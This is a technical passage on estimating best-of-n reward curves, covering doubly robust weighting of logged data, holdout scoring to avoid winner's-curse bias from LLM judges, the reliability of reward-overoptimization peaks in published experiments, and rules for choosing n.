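The usual way to reweight logged data needs the probability that the model gives to the whole response, which companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal. Here we need only F, and we can estimate it by sampling more responses and scoring them with the proxy. Putting the observed share straight into nFⁿ⁻¹ would give a biased weight, for the same reason that the with-replacement estimator is biased. The unbiased version averages over subsets of the other N − 1 responses. If L of them score lower than the logged one, the weight is

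n × C(L, n−1) / C(N−1, n−1),

which is exactly N times the response's rank weight. This makes it easy to see why the method works. The logged response is equally likely to be any of the N responses in the pool, so averaging over the N possibilities gives back the ordinary subset average.

This estimate is very noisy, because most logged responses get almost no weight and a few get an enormous one. Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the noise with predicted rewards. They fit a model that predicts the true reward of any response, apply it to the whole pool, and compute the subset average of the predictions. They then correct it using the logged response:

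estimate = subset average of predictions + weight × (true reward − predicted reward).

Here is the calculation for the earlier pool of six at n = 2. The proxy overrates the top response, and we assume the predictions do too.

| Rank of the logged response | True reward | Predicted reward | Weight | Estimate from weighting alone | Estimate with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 3.33 |
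| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.2 | 4.80 | 4.53 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1.6 | 8.00 | 4.93 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.00 | −2.67 |
| Average | | | | 2.80 | 2.80 |

The predictions alone give 3.33, which is 0.53 too high. The corrections average −0.53, so the final estimate is right on average. This holds for any predictions, because the average correction is always the negative of the weighted average prediction error. The only requirement is that we fit the prediction model on other data. If we fitted it to the logged rewards, its errors on those responses would be smaller than on new ones.

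Better predictions reduce the noise. In the table, the standard deviation over the six possible logged responses is 2.79 with weighting alone and 2.53 with predictions. If the model had predicted 2 instead of 4 for the top response, the standard deviation would have been 1.15, and the average would still have been 2.80.

Statisticians call this kind of estimate *doubly robust* because it is usually right if either the weights or the predictions are right. In best-of-n we know the selection rule, so the weights are right on average.

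### How well the correction works

Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on the 3,973 school mathematics questions and stored pools of 512 responses described earlier. They fitted the prediction model on another 3,500 questions from the same dataset, GSM8K. In each of 500 repetitions, they revealed whether one randomly chosen response per question was correct and used the others only for ranking. They then compared the estimates with the accuracy computed from all the stored responses. They used three small language models, with two reward models as proxies.

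| Proxy | Language model | Bias of predictions alone | Interval width, weighting alone | Coverage | Interval width, doubly robust | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | Gemma | 0.097 | 0.625 | 93% | 0.364 | 90% |
| OASST | Llama | 0.029 | 0.703 | 93% | 0.280 | 88% |
| OASST | Qwen | 0.018 | 0.726 | 94% | 0.225 | 85% |
| Skywork | Gemma | 0.041 | 0.704 | 95% | 0.252 | 89% |
| Skywork | Llama | −0.013 | 0.737 | 92% | 0.134 | 75% |
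| Skywork | Qwen | 0.015 | 0.727 | 93% | 0.168 | 78% |

*Estimates of accuracy at n = 256. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true value.*

Both estimators that use the true rewards had a bias of at most 0.01. The doubly robust intervals were 1.7 to 5.5 times narrower than those from weighting alone, but they contained the true value less often than they should, and the narrowest ones were the least reliable. A likely reason is that the interval depends on how much the corrections vary, and at n = 256 only a few prompts have a sizeable correction. If the prompts with large prediction errors are not among them, the interval is too narrow.

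The predictions alone are a stand-in grader of the kind described earlier. Their intervals were at most 0.007 wide and never contained the true value. Even so, their root mean squared error was lower than the doubly robust estimate's in all six cases (0.013 against 0.040 for Skywork with Llama), because their bias was smaller than its noise. But the test favoured the predictions, because Schweisthal and colleagues had calibrated them on thousands of similar questions, and more graded prompts would reduce the noise but not the bias.

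The intervals are wide because the 3,973 grades have an effective number of only about 25 at n = 256. A larger pool would barely help, since even with an unlimited pool the effective number is P(2n − 1)/n², or 31 at n = 256. At n = 8 this formula gives 931, so the method is much more useful at small n.

Schweisthal and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they controlled the error in the predictions. The model usually gave one of 16 decent responses, but 4 percent of the time it gave one of eight poor responses that the proxy overrated. When the predictions also overrated the poor responses, the estimate from predictions alone was too high by 0.049 at n = 8 and by 0.369 at n = 256. The doubly robust estimate was off by at most 0.003. But at n = 256 its interval was 0.455 wide, compared with 0.377 for weighting alone, so bad predictions can make the estimate noisier than using no predictions.

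The ungraded pool also adds noise, but with 4,096 extra responses per prompt it raised the variance at n = 256 by only 1.9 percent. Extra responses need only a proxy score, so you can usually make this part of the error small by adding more of them.

If we can choose which response to grade, then to estimate the reward at n = 256 we should draw one response from each pool with probability equal to its rank weight at that n, rather than uniformly. Its true reward is an unbiased estimate with no further weighting. For right-or-wrong answers, the 95 percent interval from 3,973 such grades is at most 0.031 wide, much narrower than any in the table. Each draw suits only one n, so a grid of nine sizes from 1 to 256 needs up to nine grades per prompt, though the same response will sometimes serve for several sizes. The weighting method is for cases where someone else has already chosen which responses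 to grade.

The weighting also works for comparisons, where raters see two responses and say which is better. If both logged responses are independent draws from the same model, we can estimate how often a best-of-n response would beat an ordinary one by giving each comparison the best-of-n weight of its first response. The second response needs no weight. Schweisthal and colleagues derive this extension but do not test it.

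### Grading a winner with the scores that chose it

Noise in the true reward, such as a grader accidentally giving a good answer a low mark, increases the variance of the subset average but does not bias it, provided that the noise did not influence which response won. The average becomes biased when the same scores are used both to pick the winner and to evaluate it.

This happens easily when a language model acts as the judge, because it can give different scores to the same answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two such judges each scored the same answers 50 times. Measurement error made up 23 percent of the variance of one judge's scores and 42 percent of the other's. This error can also change which answer wins. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight attempts at reading each of 39 tables, and repeated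 the scoring three times in all. The set of top-scoring attempts was the same all three times for only 16 of the tables.

Suppose that two responses are equally good, with a true mean score of 0, and the judge gives each of them +1 or −1 at random. The higher score is +1 unless both are −1, so on average it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The winner seems better than average, but all we have selected is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the general case. The winner's score overstates its true value by

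(1 − h²) × σ × κₙ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κₙ is the expected highest value among n standard normal draws. For n = 16, κₙ is 1.77. If the two judges' error shares applied within a pool, the overstatement would be about 0.4σ for the better judge and 0.7σ for the worse one. Within a pool it is probably larger, because responses to one question differ less in quality than responses to different questions.

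Shah and Li solve this by never grading a response with a score that helped select it. Suppose every response has three scores. We select the response with the highest average of scores 1 and 2, and grade it with score 3. We then do the same with score 1 held out for grading, and again with score 2, and average the three grades. For example, suppose response A has scores 9, 6 and 3, and response B has scores 5, 4 and 6. Scores 1 and 2 select A, whose grade is 3. Scores 2 and 3 select B, whose grade is 5. Scores 1 and 3 select A, whose grade is 6. The average of the three grades is about 4.7.

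| Scores that select | Winner | Winner's average on those scores | Winner's held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 7.5 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | B | 5.0 | 5 |
| 3 and 1 | A | 6.0 | 6 |
| Average | | 6.17 | 4.67 |

For a whole pool, the subset average does the rest. With K scores per response, we can use the earlier function `curve` and get the estimate for every n:

```
holdout(scores):
    K = number of scores per response
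    for k = 1 to K:
        key = each response's average over all scores except the kth
        estimate[k] = curve(key, the kth scores)
    return average of estimate[1] to estimate[K]
```

In simulated pools of 16 responses with n = 4, Shah and Li found that grading the selected response with the same scores used to select it overstated the reward by between 0.02 and 0.43, on a scale where the responses' true means lay between 0 and 1. They detected no bias in the holdout estimate.

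### How many scores the judge must give

The holdout estimate with three scores per response describes a system that selects on the average of two. A real system that selects on the average of three may not do better. Shah and Li give an example with two responses whose true means are 0 and 0.5 and whose scores are off by +1 or −1 at random. Selecting on one score gives an expected reward of 0.375, and selecting on the average of two gives 0.344.

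In general, let J be the number of scores per response that the system uses to select, and K the number we have. Shah and Li prove that an estimate from these scores can be unbiased for every judge error distribution only if J is smaller than K. The reason is the same polynomial argument that ruled out n above N. If scores are 0 or 1, the expected value of anything we calculate from K scores per response is a polynomial of degree at most K in each response's mean score. The system's expected reward has degree J + 1, because J scores choose the winner and the winner's mean score enters once more as the reward. So J + 1 can't exceed K.

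We can avoid the limit by selecting with all the scores and then having the judge score the winner once more, because that last score is unbiased. For one run of best-of-n this takes nJ + 1 scores, or 25 for n = 8 and J = 3. This design can also use scores more efficiently when J is smaller than K. In a simulation with n = 8 and J = 1, scoring every response once and then rescoring only the winner gave about 20 percent less variance than the rotating scheme for the same number of scores. This comparison doesn't include the compute needed to generate the responses.

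When selection uses as many scores as possible (J = K − 1), the mean squared error of the best unbiased estimate shrinks only in proportion to σ²/√K in the worst case, where σ² is now the variance of the judge's error. A biased estimate can achieve σ²/K. Quadrupling the number of scores therefore halves the unbiased estimate's error and quarters the biased estimate's. For two equally good responses, Shah and Li's formulas give the following comparison between the unbiased estimate and the simplest biased one, which takes the higher of the two average scores.

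| Scores per response, K | Holdout error (in units of σ²) | Biased error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.357 | 0.250 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.118 | 0.063 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 0.044 | 0.016 | 2.8 |

The drawback of the holdout estimate comes from pools where two responses have nearly the same average score, because leaving out one score can change the winner. A response tends to win when we leave out one of its low scores, and that low score becomes its grade. The estimate is therefore too low in these pools, while it is slightly too high in pools with a clear winner. These errors cancel on average, but near-ties are rare when K is large, so the estimate has to be much too low in the few pools that have them.

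The biased estimate does not always have the lower error at a given K. With 16 scores per response and eight equally good responses, the holdout estimate's error at n = 4 was 0.045 and the biased estimate's was 0.080. At n = 8, where the whole pool is one set, the holdout estimate's error was 0.182 and the biased estimate's was 0.150. The biased estimate had the lower error whenever exactly two responses tied for best.

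This drawback is small or absent for most best-of-n curves. Systems usually score each response once, so J = 1, and two scores per response are enough. We sort the pool by the first score and average the second, then swap the two scores and average the resulting curves. If we add more scores while keeping J = 1, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Averaging over many prompts also favours the unbiased estimate, as it did in the comparison with the with-replacement estimator.

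Shah and Li's proof assumes that repeated scores of a response are independent. All their experiments use simulated scores, so they have not tested whether real judges meet this condition. A judge that scores a response several times in one session might repeat the same mistake. When they simulated this with n = 4 and eight scores per response, the holdout estimate was too high by 0.04 when scores of the same response had a correlation of 0.1, and by 0.24 when the correlation was 0.8. Running the judge calls in random order and in separate sessions should reduce the risk.

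Even with independent scores, the holdout method estimates the judge's average score, which can differ from the true reward. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, found that their scores were precise but wrong in a direction that differed from judge to judge, so that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Much of the variation between repeated scores came from the sampling temperature, and at temperature 0 one of the 11 judges gave identical scores on every repeat. With such a judge, the held-out score is the same as the scores used to choose the winner, so the holdout estimate equals the one it was meant to correct. If the judge overrates a response, both estimates include the full error.

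## Pool sizes and peaks in published experiments

In a pool of N responses, about 2N/n − 1 of them determine the best-of-n estimate. We need only the pool size and the number of prompts to apply this to a published curve, so we can judge how far to trust each part of the curve even if it has no error bars.

### A curve form tested beyond its data

Most later experiments copy the design that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Gao's team used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to score 100,000 pairs of responses, and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs.

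They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and looked for a formula that fits the gold-reward curve. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they settled on

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over the plain model and each proxy has its own α and β. This is a parabola. It starts with slope α, peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. (The caption of their plot of predicted peak heights gives α/(2β), which is the position.) As the proxy grows, β shrinks smoothly, so larger proxies lose less from heavy selection.

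Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the gold rewards followed the curves they had fitted to the smaller values of n. I find this more convincing than a good fit to existing data, although they show the agreement only in a plot, without a numerical error. The proxy curves were less accurate. A straight line in d looked right but fitted badly, and their extrapolations were too low.

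They computed every point with the subset average, but they state neither N nor the number of prompts. Since N can't be smaller than n, the test needed at least 60,000 responses per prompt. If N was exactly 60,000, the effective number of responses per prompt was 119 at n = 1,000, 11 at n = 10,000, 3 at n = 30,000 and 1 at n = 60,000. Because d grows slowly with n, about 85 percent of the tested stretch, measured in d, lies below n = 30,000. Only the remaining 15 percent is estimated from three or fewer effective responses per prompt, and we can't tell how noisy that part is without the number of prompts.

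Their appendix lists the winners for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the winner is a sponge, the usual answer, with a gold score of 0.48. A sentence about a tornado wins at both n = 100 and n = 1,000 (−0.34), a bore hole at n = 3,000 (0.27), and a pothole at n = 30,000 (0.55). The proxy reward never falls as n grows, while the gold reward goes up and down without any pattern. The parabola appears only after averaging over many prompts.

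The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge. Any peak in these curves is therefore a peak in the scores of a 6-billion-parameter model, and human ratings might peak elsewhere.

### Five proxies on one set of prompts

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeats the experiment with open models and does give the pool size, which was 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. The answers came from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and generating and scoring all 12.5 million took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion.

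The curves extend to n = N = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. At that n, the effective number of responses is 1 per prompt, or 1,000 over all 1,000 prompts. At n = 1,000, the total is about 24,000. If the gold scores of the top answers vary by one standard deviation, the pools add a standard error of only 0.03 standard deviations at n = 12,500. Of the experiments in this section with a known pool size, this one has the most evidence at very large n.

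Even so, the researchers found overoptimization difficult to observe with clean labels and attributed this to their limited n. They therefore deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree, and the decline became visible. The lack of a clear peak below 12,500 with clean labels is thus weak evidence about larger n.

The error bars in this study show the standard deviation over five proxies that differed only in random seed. They reflect variation between training runs but not the choice of prompts, because all five proxies ranked answers to the same prompts. Some of the proxies overoptimized, while the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not, so the average curve may not resemble any single proxy's curve.

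In a comparison at n = 12,500 with noisy labels, an ensemble that averages the five proxies and subtracts a penalty where they disagree beat the single proxies on 58.2 percent of prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points across the five. At n = N each prompt contributes only one response per method, so the sample of 1,000 prompts alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. The ensemble's lead over 50 percent is about five standard errors, which is too large to be explained by sampling noise alone.

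With noisy labels, ensembles raised the gold score at n = 12,500 by up to about 75 percent over a single proxy. But if the single proxy's gold score peaks at a smaller n, part of that gain comes from measuring the score after it has declined.

### Taking the highest measured point as the peak

Aouad and colleagues studied how much higher the peak gets when the proxy is trained on more comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Their training sets ranged from M = 600 to M = 300,000 comparisons.

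To measure the curves, they drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 other prompts, about a third of them about coding. They computed the subset average at logarithmically spaced values of n up to the full pool. For four of the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, they plot the gains in gold and proxy reward relative to n = 1, with clean and with noisy training labels. They took the highest measured point of each gold curve as its peak. They analyze the heights of these peaks but don't tabulate the values of n at which they occur.

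For ten proxies of 0.6 billion parameters with clean labels, the heights closely follow

peak gain = a + b√(log M),

with an R² of 0.992, which means that the formula accounts for 99.2 percent of the variation between the ten heights. They had derived this form from a simple model before fitting it. In the model, rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data can't help us choose among responses that appear in no comparison, so the gain can't exceed the expected best of the 2M. For normal rewards that is at most about σ√(2 log 2M). Selection sets a second limit, since a policy with a KL divergence of K from the plain model can gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller of the two limits applies.

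The R² of 0.992 for √(log M) overstates how firmly the experiment supports that form, because plain log M gives 0.990. The researchers' own test finds no difference between the two for the smallest proxy. At the ten values of M, √(log M) is almost exactly a straight-line function of log M (R² of 0.998), so the two are hard to distinguish with ten points. The test does favour √(log M) for the two larger proxies, but with noisy labels log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better. The experiment does rule out much faster growth, since √M gives an R² of 0.803 and M gives 0.571.

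M is also confounded with the number of prompts. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the training set by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. The same data would support a law in the number of prompts instead of M.

The table shows how precisely the experiment measures each height. The gains are measured in standard deviations, and the table assumes that the gold scores of the top responses have a spread of one of these units around their average. It includes only the noise from the pools.

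| n | Effective responses per prompt | Over 128 prompts | Standard error from the pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 15 | 1,920 | 0.02 |
| 2,048 | 7 | 896 | 0.03 |
| 4,096 | 3 | 384 | 0.05 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 128 | 0.09 |

The point at n = 8,192 averages 128 separate runs of best-of-8,192. That is enough to show that a proxy has lost most of its gain by then, but not enough to tell whether a curve starts to fall just before the end. The difference between n = 4,096 and n = 8,192 has a standard error of about 0.05 from the pools, so a fall of less than 0.1 between these points could easily be due to chance.

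If the highest point is the last one, the experiment did not reach a peak, and the recorded height is only a lower limit. This could affect the law, because the curves for the proxies with the most training data are the most likely to be still rising at n = 8,192, and cutting them short would make the growth with M look slower than it is. Recorded heights can also be overestimates, because the highest of several noisy points is on average a little too high.

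The R² doesn't reveal any of these errors, since all ten proxies rank the same million or so responses. If the 128 prompts happen to be easy to improve, all ten heights are too high but still lie on a smooth curve.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the analysis with *exponential tilting*, an idealised form of reinforcement learning that weights each stored response in proportion to e^(βs), where s is its proxy reward and β is now the strength of selection. The law fits about equally well, with an R² of 0.991. But tilting treats the pool as everything the model could produce, as the with-replacement estimator does, so its KL divergence can't exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. At that limit, all the weight is on the top response in each pool. The agreement is therefore evidence that the law doesn't depend on the selection method, but it isn't a test of the noise in the pools.

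### A peak at n = 1 and a curve that has not turned

The gold rewards so far came from reward models. For school mathematics problems we can check the answers, and Schweisthal and colleagues did so for 512 stored responses to each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. They plot accuracy and proxy reward against n for three small language models, with the reward model OASST as the proxy, and the three accuracy curves look very different.

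| Language model | Change in accuracy from n = 1 to n = 256 | Best n |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +4.23 points | Between 2 and 128 |
| Llama | −0.51 points | Between 2 and 128 |
| Qwen | −1.50 points | 1 |

At some smaller n, Gemma's gain is at least 4.84 points, so its accuracy drops at least 0.6 points by n = 256. For Qwen, any selection by this proxy lowers accuracy. That loss depends on the proxy as much as on the model, because with another reward model, Skywork, best-of-256 raises Qwen's accuracy by 3.11 points.

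Schweisthal and colleagues treat the test-set accuracies as exact when they judge other methods. These accuracies are exact for the stored responses, but both the responses and the questions are samples. At n = 1 the estimate averages all 512 responses per question, so it has almost no pool noise. At n = 256 the effective sample size is 3 per question, or 3,957 in all, which gives a standard error of at most 0.8 points for right-or-wrong answers. Qwen's loss of 1.50 points is about two of these standard errors, or more if the true noise is smaller. Llama's loss of 0.51 points could be noise.

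Bhatnagar used much smaller pools but reported the uncertainty best. The experiment has 398 prompts for an image generator, with 32 images per prompt. Best-of-n picks the image for which a vision-language model gives the highest probability to "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. The true reward is 1 if two other automatic judges both pass the image. Accuracy rises from 41.2 percent at n = 1 to 58.8 percent at n = 16 and 60.3 percent at n = 32.

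The curve shows no sign of a peak, but its end is weak evidence either way. The effective number is 3 per prompt at n = 16 and 1 at n = 32, and the difference between these two points has a standard error of up to 1.5 points from the pools alone, which is as large as the rise. The true curve might still be climbing or might be flat.

Bhatnagar mainly asked how large n must be for best-of-n to match a single image from a version of the generator trained with reinforcement learning. That version gets 68.0 percent right. With a perfect picker, the curve crosses this level at n = 7.5 (95 percent interval 5.9 to 10.0, from resampling whole prompts). With the vision-language model as picker, the curve stays below this level up to n = 32.

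The study also shows why it helps to average over subsets. When Bhatnagar drew one random set of 16 images per prompt, a picker with 38 billion parameters chose correct images 4.3 points more often than one with 8 billion, according to both the automatic judges and human labellers. Averaged over all sets of 16 from the pool, the larger picker's advantage was under one point according to the automatic judges. Most of the 4.3-point gap may have come from which 16 images were drawn.

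The automatic judges were also stricter than human labellers. On the same 398 winners at n = 16, people accepted 70.4 percent and the two judges together accepted 58.0 percent. But one of the judges, itself a vision-language model, was too lenient on images the picker had selected. It passed 34.7 percent of the winners that people rejected, compared with 18.8 percent of the rejected images from the reinforcement-learning version, which no picker had selected. Because this judge shares errors with the picker, a curve graded by it alone would be too high.

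### The experiments side by side

The table below gives the effective number of responses per prompt at each peak. Three experiments give no numerical position for the peak, so their rows show the effective number at particular values of n instead.

| Experiment | Pool size N | Prompts P | Largest n | Effective responses per prompt at the peak | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Not stated, at least 60,000 for the advance test | Not stated | 60,000 | Unknown; if N = 60,000, 119 at n = 1,000 and 1 at n = 60,000 | None stated |
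| *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* | 12,500 | 1,000 | 12,500 | 24 at n = 1,000 and 1 at n = 12,500 | Spread over five proxies, not over prompts |
| Aouad and colleagues | 8,192 | 128 | 8,192 | 15 at n = 1,024 and 1 at n = 8,192 | Only tests between fitted formulas |
| Schweisthal and colleagues, Qwen | 512 | 1,319 | 256 | 512, with the peak at n = 1 | None stated for these curves |
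| Schweisthal and colleagues, Gemma and Llama | 512 | 1,319 | 256 | Between 7 and 383, with the peak between n = 128 and n = 2 | None stated for these curves |
| Bhatnagar, vision-language picker | 32 | 398 | 32 | No peak found; 1 at n = 32 | 95 percent intervals from resampling prompts |

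## Locating the peak and sizing the pool

None of the experiments in that table includes an error bar for the position of its peak, which determines how many responses to draw in best-of-n. To find the peak and judge how far off its estimated position may be, we can start from how the estimated reward changes when n increases by one.

### Why the curve turns

Moving from n to n + 1 leaves the pool alone and changes only the rank weights. The new weight of rank i is its old weight times

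(i − n)(n + 1) / (n(N − n)).

This factor is above one when i is greater than n(N+1)/(n+1), which is also the average rank of the winner in a set of n. Raising n by one therefore moves weight from ranks below this average to ranks above it. The curve rises only while the responses that gain weight are better on average than those that lose it, counting each in proportion to its change in weight.

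In the pool of six, the threshold rank for going from n = 2 to n = 3 is 4.67, so only ranks 5 and 6 gain weight.

| Rank | True reward | Weight at n = 2 | Weight at n = 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.067 | 0 | −0.067 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.133 | 0.050 | −0.083 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.150 | −0.050 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.267 | 0.300 | +0.033 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |

A fifth of the total weight moves from responses with an average true reward of 2.17 to responses with an average of 1.67. The estimate therefore falls by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, from 2.80 to 2.70.

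Each time n increases by one, about the top (N − n)/(n + 1) ranks gain weight. With N = 8,192 and n = 1,024, these are the top seven samples in each pool, so whether the curve is still rising at 1,024 depends on how those seven compare with the few dozen just below them.

We can also write the step as one sum. If i* is the threshold n(N+1)/(n+1), then

R̂(n+1) − R̂(n) = (n+1)/(n(N−n)) × Σ wᵢ (i − i*) rᵢ.

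The sum is the covariance between proxy rank and true reward among the winners at the current n. The curve rises while this covariance is positive, meaning that winners with a higher proxy rank tend to have a higher true reward, and falls once it is negative. With many prompts and pools of equal size, every pool has the same weights, so rᵢ becomes the average true reward at rank i over all prompts.

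For an unlimited pool, the place of rᵢ goes to Q(u), the average true reward at position u in the proxy ranking. Best-of-n gives position u the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and Khalaf and colleagues differentiate this with respect to n to get the condition for the peak:

∫ Q(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u from 0 to 1.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive only above u = e^(−1/n), which is roughly the top 1/n of responses. If the curve peaks at n = 100, the top one percent of responses are no better on average than the responses below them, using the same kind of weighting as in the table.

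### Solving for the peak with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues built the HedgeTune algorithm on this condition. It replaces each proxy score in a pool with its position between 0 and 1 and turns the integral into a sum over the pool. It then uses a standard method such as bisection to find the n that makes the sum zero, and rounds that n to the nearest whole number. The algorithm needs a proxy score and a true reward for every response but no access to the model's probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues treat this as a one-time calibration, for which a slow judge or a large reward model could supply the true rewards.

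The first test of HedgeTune used a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which makes the best-of-n curve proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). The continuous peak is at √(12 × 13) = 12.49, so n = 12 and n = 13 tie exactly, and HedgeTune recovered this peak. The second test used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and a proxy that ranked them in the same order as the true reward, except among the top 5 to 20 percent, where it reversed the order. The true reward rose and then fell as n increased, and HedgeTune located the peak.

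A more realistic experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, about ten million gold scores in all, and proxies with 44 million parameters. Khalaf and colleagues describe finding a good n by an ordinary search over its values, so the experiment does not test HedgeTune. Where selecting by the proxy lowered the gold reward from the start, the best n was 1.

The formula and the Reddit test show that the method works when true rewards are plentiful, but they don't show how much the chosen n would change with a different pool. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that HedgeTune gives no measure of uncertainty. HedgeTune also treats the pool as the whole distribution, as the with-replacement estimator does, so the pool must be much larger than the n it returns.

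A more serious risk is that the condition holds at every turn of the curve, including a trough. Khalaf and colleagues rely on their theorem that the curve turns at most once. They also predict its shape from the two ends of the ranking, so that if Q rises at both the bottom and the top, the curve should improve steadily. But the proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that itself changes with n. Take Q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰, which is bounded and rises at both ends. Its curve is

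n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + 0.5n/(n+100),

which climbs to 0.53 at n = 3, drops to 0.31 at n = 54 and is back at 0.46 by n = 1,000. Bisection between n = 10 and n = 1,000 would return 54, the worst choice in that range. Khalaf and colleagues also found real proxies whose true reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at larger n.

Computing the whole subset-average curve avoids the problem, because the curve's highest point is a peak by definition. The equation still helps explain why the curve turns.

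HedgeTune can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which picks one of the n responses at random with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is the proxy score. The choice is nearly random when λ is small and approaches best-of-n as λ grows. In the Reddit test with a proxy that was misleading only in its top 5 percent, the tuned rule beat plain best-of-n by about 10 percent from about n = 50. Soft best-of-n suits a system that must draw a fixed n that is already past the peak.

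### Two errors in the highest measured point

Reading the peak off the estimated curve overstates its height, because the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be one whose error was positive. This is the winner's curse again, this time across values of n. If two values of n have the same true reward, the higher estimate exceeds it on average by 0.4 times the standard error of the difference between the estimates. In the earlier example with 100 prompts and pools of 8,192, the difference between n = 1,024 and n = 4,096 had a standard error of 0.017, so the overstatement is about 0.007. With a single prompt it would be 0.07.

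The estimated position of the peak is also biased towards large n, because the noise is greatest there. Suppose in the same example that the true reward is 0.60 at n = 64 and 0.55 at both n = 8 and n = 8,192, and that every prompt's curve has the same shape. The standard error of the difference between n = 8 and n = 64 is below 0.003, so the estimated reward will practically never be higher at n = 8 than at n = 64. The standard error of the difference between n = 64 and n = 8,192 is 0.041, so the estimated reward is higher at n = 8,192 in about one experiment in nine.

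Splitting the prompts in half corrects the selection bias in the estimated reward at the peak. We choose n on one half and estimate the reward at that n on the other half, whose errors did not influence the choice. Splitting does not help locate the peak more accurately, which requires either more data or a rule that gives less weight to noisy estimates.

### Choosing n by a lower bound

Schweisthal and colleagues measured how often a noisy curve leads to a harmful choice of n. In each of 100 runs, they estimated accuracy at n = 1, 2, 4, …, 256 from one graded answer per school mathematics question and chose an n. They counted a run as harmful if the chosen n was less accurate than n = 1 on the 1,319 test questions.

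With Qwen as the language model and OASST as the proxy reward model, the best n is 1 and every larger n gives worse results. Both estimators in the table use the graded answers. One only weights them, while the doubly robust one also uses predicted rewards.

| Rule | Estimator | Median n chosen | Change in accuracy (points) | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | Weighting alone | 32 | −0.84 | 77% |
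| Highest estimate | Doubly robust | 64 | −0.82 | 73% |
| Highest lower bound | Weighting alone | 1 | 0.00 | 1% |
| Highest lower bound | Doubly robust | 1 | −0.19 | 14% |
| Always n = 256 | None | 256 | −1.50 | 100% |

Both estimators are essentially unbiased at every n, but picking the n with the highest estimate did harm in about three runs out of four. The median choices of n were 32 and 64, which shows the drift towards large n.

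The safer rule uses each prompt's improvement over n = 1, which is its estimate at n minus its estimate at n = 1. The subtraction removes the part of a prompt's difficulty that is the same at every n. The average improvement minus c standard errors is a lower bound on the true improvement. If we had fixed a single n in advance, c = 1.645 would make the bound hold 95 percent of the time. But we search eight sizes, and the search tends to pick one whose bound is too high by luck, so c must be larger. If the errors at the eight sizes were independent, c would have to be 2.49. They are correlated, so the right value is lower and depends on the data.

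Schweisthal and colleagues find it by simulation, using the random multipliers described earlier, one per prompt. They record the largest standardized error over all sizes in each of 2,000 repeats and take the 95th percentile as c. The rule then picks the size with the highest lower bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. The same procedure works on ordinary subset-average curves:

```
safe_n(curves, sizes, repeats):
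    P = number of prompts
    for every n in sizes except 1:
        D[i][n] = curves[i][n] - curves[i][1], for every prompt i
        mean[n] = average of D[i][n] over prompts
        se[n] = standard deviation of D[i][n] / sqrt(P)
    for b = 1 to repeats:
        draw one standard normal number z[i] per prompt
        for every n in sizes except 1:
            error[n] = sum over i of z[i] * (D[i][n] - mean[n]) / P
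        top[b] = highest error[n] / se[n] over all n
    c = 95th percentile of top
    lower[n] = mean[n] - c * se[n]
    return the n with the highest lower[n], or 1 if none is above 0
```

If all the bounds hold, any size with a positive bound is better than n = 1, so the rule should do harm in at most 5 percent of experiments. With the doubly robust estimate, it did harm in 14 percent. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of many prompts, and at n = 256 the 3,973 graded answers were equivalent to only about 25. When Schweisthal and colleagues extended the search to n = 512, the harm rate rose from 14 to 33 percent, while the rate with the weighting estimate stayed at about 1 percent. It is therefore wise to exclude sizes whose estimates depend on only a handful of responses, and to do so before looking at those estimates.

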